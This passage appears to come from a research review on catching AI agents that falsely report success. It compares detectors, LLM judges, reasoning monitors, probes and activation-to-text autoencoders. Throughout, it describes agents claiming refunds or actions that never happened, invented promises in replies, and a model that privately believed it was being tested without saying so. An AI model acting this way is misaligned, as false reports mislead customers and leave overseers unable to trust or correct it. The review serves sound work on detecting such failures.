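Suppose a shop's agent completes 1,000 runs, 70 of which are false successes, and an employee has time to review 100. When Advani's detector flagged a tenth of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. The employee would therefore find about 50 of the 70 false successes by reviewing the flagged runs, compared with about seven by reviewing 100 runs at random.

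Advani reports that the best judge found only 13% of false successes when it also flagged 10% of runs, but the two figures come from different mixtures of runs. About 58% of the judge's flags were correct, which implies that about 45% of the runs in its set were false successes. Even a perfect judge could find only 22% of the false successes in that set by flagging 10% of runs.

The detector's figures probably come from the easier test, which used familiar tasks, because they imply an AUROC of about 0.91 or more. The table therefore estimates what each monitor would find among the same 1,000 runs. Except in the top row, the estimates assume that the scores of false and real successes form bell curves of equal width.

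| How the shop picks 100 runs | AUROC | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, at Advani's reported rates | 0.91 or more | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Detector, unfamiliar tasks | 0.83 | 32 | 38 | 68 |
| Detector, unfamiliar domain | 0.69 | 18 | 52 | 82 |
| Best judge | 0.64 | 14 | 56 | 86 |
| At random | 0.50 | 7 | 63 | 93 |

The detector still beats the judge, but by a smaller margin than 72% to 13%. On unfamiliar tasks, the employee reads about three runs for every false success found when the detector picks the runs, compared with seven when the judge does.

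False alarms take up more of the employee's time as false successes become rarer. If the shop's agent were as reliable as the telecom agents, 1,000 runs would contain about four false successes. Even at Advani's reported rates, the same detector would catch three of them and raise more than 50 false alarms.

### Newer judges and easier questions

Judges have done better in other studies, partly because the question was easier. In MIRAGE-Bench, Zhang and colleagues compared three judges with people on 160 decisions. The judges agreed with people on 76 to 77% of all the decisions, and on 79 to 90% of those that people had scored as hallucinations. These judges examined one frozen decision at a time, with instructions describing the risk to look for, while Advani's judges had to search a whole conversation for an error that nobody had described. The frozen decisions also came with enough evidence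 to settle them, which ordinary runs may lack.

Judge models have improved as well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested several on 292 web runs that experts had labelled. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.933, GPT-5.6 with reasoning 0.918 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 0.874. The best of the *decision models*, which are fast because they return a probability without writing any text, reached 0.921.

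This is far above Advani's 0.64, but the tests differ. Subramanian's included every kind of failure, such as runs in which the agent kept repeating the same steps, whereas Advani's included only failures that looked like successes. Of the runs that the judges from OpenAI and Anthropic marked as successful, 11 to 23% had failed. The judges often missed unintended side effects, so they could miss a shop's agent refunding the right order and then cancelling another.

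Confident wording seems to sway these judges less. In a separate test, Subramanian showed judges two answers and added a sentence to the wrong one claiming that its author had double-checked every step. This reversed at most 5% of the correct verdicts by the OpenAI and Anthropic judges. However, the judges had instructions to ignore such claims, and they were comparing answers to questions, not agents' reports.

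Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs of agents that operate phones and had people label each a success or a failure. LLM judges agreed with the final labels in 76 to 91% of cases, depending on the model and the method. Pairs of people agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences. Different models shared the weakness of accepting a screen that looked right without verifying the answer on it.

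A judge's overall accuracy can obscure how often it accepts failed runs, the error that matters most here. Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, 30 of these 48 errors were rejections of successful runs. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were acceptances of failed runs. A team looking for false successes would do better with GPT-5-mini, the stricter judge, even if it had to tolerate more false alarms.

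The researchers also trained a phone agent with rewards from judges. Its best success rate on easy tasks was 40 to 45% across three judges, and 55% when a program that checked the state provided the reward instead. A judge that accepts failed runs rewards the agent for them, as the reward view describes.

Judges agree most closely with people when given specific criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), which also concerns phone agents, a judge and human reviewers agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria across 100 runs. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave judges notes on the subgoals of each task. It reports agreement of 0.84 to 0.92, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. Someone has to write the criteria in advance, which is practical for refunds but not for requests that nobody foresaw.

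### A judge that checks the steps but not the reply

Even a high detection rate can mean nothing if the judge flags sound runs as often as faulty ones. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, measured this with a simulated support desk. A script produced correct runs, and Mohammadi then introduced one fault at a time, such as refunding an order without checking whether it was eligible. Each faulty run therefore had a twin without the fault. The useful measure is

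paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their fault-free twins flagged

One judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34 to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged their fault-free twins just as often. Its paired discrimination was zero, and could not have been higher, because it read the same text in both cases. A smaller model flagged 397 of all 400 runs, so it caught 99% of the faults but did not distinguish faulty runs from fault-free ones.

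The larger model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs when it was given the whole record and told to check each step. Both the whole record and the instructions helped. When the model was given the whole record but asked only about the reply, its paired discrimination was 0.69 instead of 1.

The same judge was poor at catching false statements in the reply. In 50 runs, Mohammadi added an invented promise or action to the reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although the record mentioned no subscription. The judge found the steps in order and passed the run with 92% confidence. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A designer who wants to catch false reports should therefore ask the judge to compare each claim in the reply with the tool outputs, though Mohammadi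 did not test this.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. When a model ran the support desk itself, a rule-based checker found fault with 13 of 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six. In the seven it passed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that read as if the matter were settled, much as the refund agent did. These figures come from small models that run on a single workstation, so stronger judges may miss fewer faults.

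### Reading the agent's reasoning

Some monitors also read the agent's reasoning text, which can expose a false report immediately, as with the links that o1-preview made up. Mohammadi cites research in which monitors that read a model's reasoning far outperformed those that saw only its actions and outputs.

Whether a monitor benefits from reading an agent's reasoning depends on whether the reasoning mentions the problem, and an agent that has misread its screen will usually reason from the misreading. When Wang and colleagues gave judges of phone runs the agent's reasoning in addition to three screenshots, the judges' accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8% with GPT-5-mini and did not change with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

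Reasoning can even make a false report more convincing. Advani found that when Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success, it had not checked the state of the environment in its reasoning. It had explained why the action should have worked, then moved on to informing the customer. A monitor that searched this reasoning for an admission of failure would have found none. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that some recent models are also harder to monitor through their reasoning than earlier ones.

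### Reading internal activity

Monitors of internal activity don't depend on what the agent writes, but their results for false reports are mixed so far. The probe that Xu and colleagues trained on impossible tasks beat judges that read the text, while Fayyazi and colleagues' probe had no clear advantage. A probe also needs labelled examples to learn from, and it returns a score without an explanation.

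Anthropic examined Mythos 5 with natural language autoencoders, which produce text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A language model's internal state at each moment of processing is a long list of numbers. One copy of the model turns this list into a written description, and another copy tries to reconstruct the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original numbers.

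This training does not directly require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In practice they are readable, and the researchers found that they became more informative as training went on. But a false detail can survive if it does not make the reconstruction worse, which may be one reason the descriptions sometimes contain hallucinations. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers used other methods to confirm such findings.

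By December 2026, Anthropic was monitoring its models in production with tools that translate their internal activity into text. Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, says these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Most businesses that use agents also cannot run such monitors themselves. A shop that rents a model over the internet receives the model's text but not its internal activity, so it depends on the developer for this kind of monitoring.

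A monitor that looks for signs of fabrication may catch an agent that describes a missing image, but it will probably miss one that misread the rejection of a refund and sincerely reports that the refund went through. A probe for the failure itself could help with the sincere agent if the model took in the rejection and then failed to use it, as the models in Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues' phone tasks did.

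A monitor that only reads the record cannot find evidence that never reached the agent, as when a payment tool returns "success" for a refund it did not issue. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that can use tools to inspect the environment, so such a judge could look up the payment. It would then be carrying out a state check as well as reading the record, with a model deciding what to look at.
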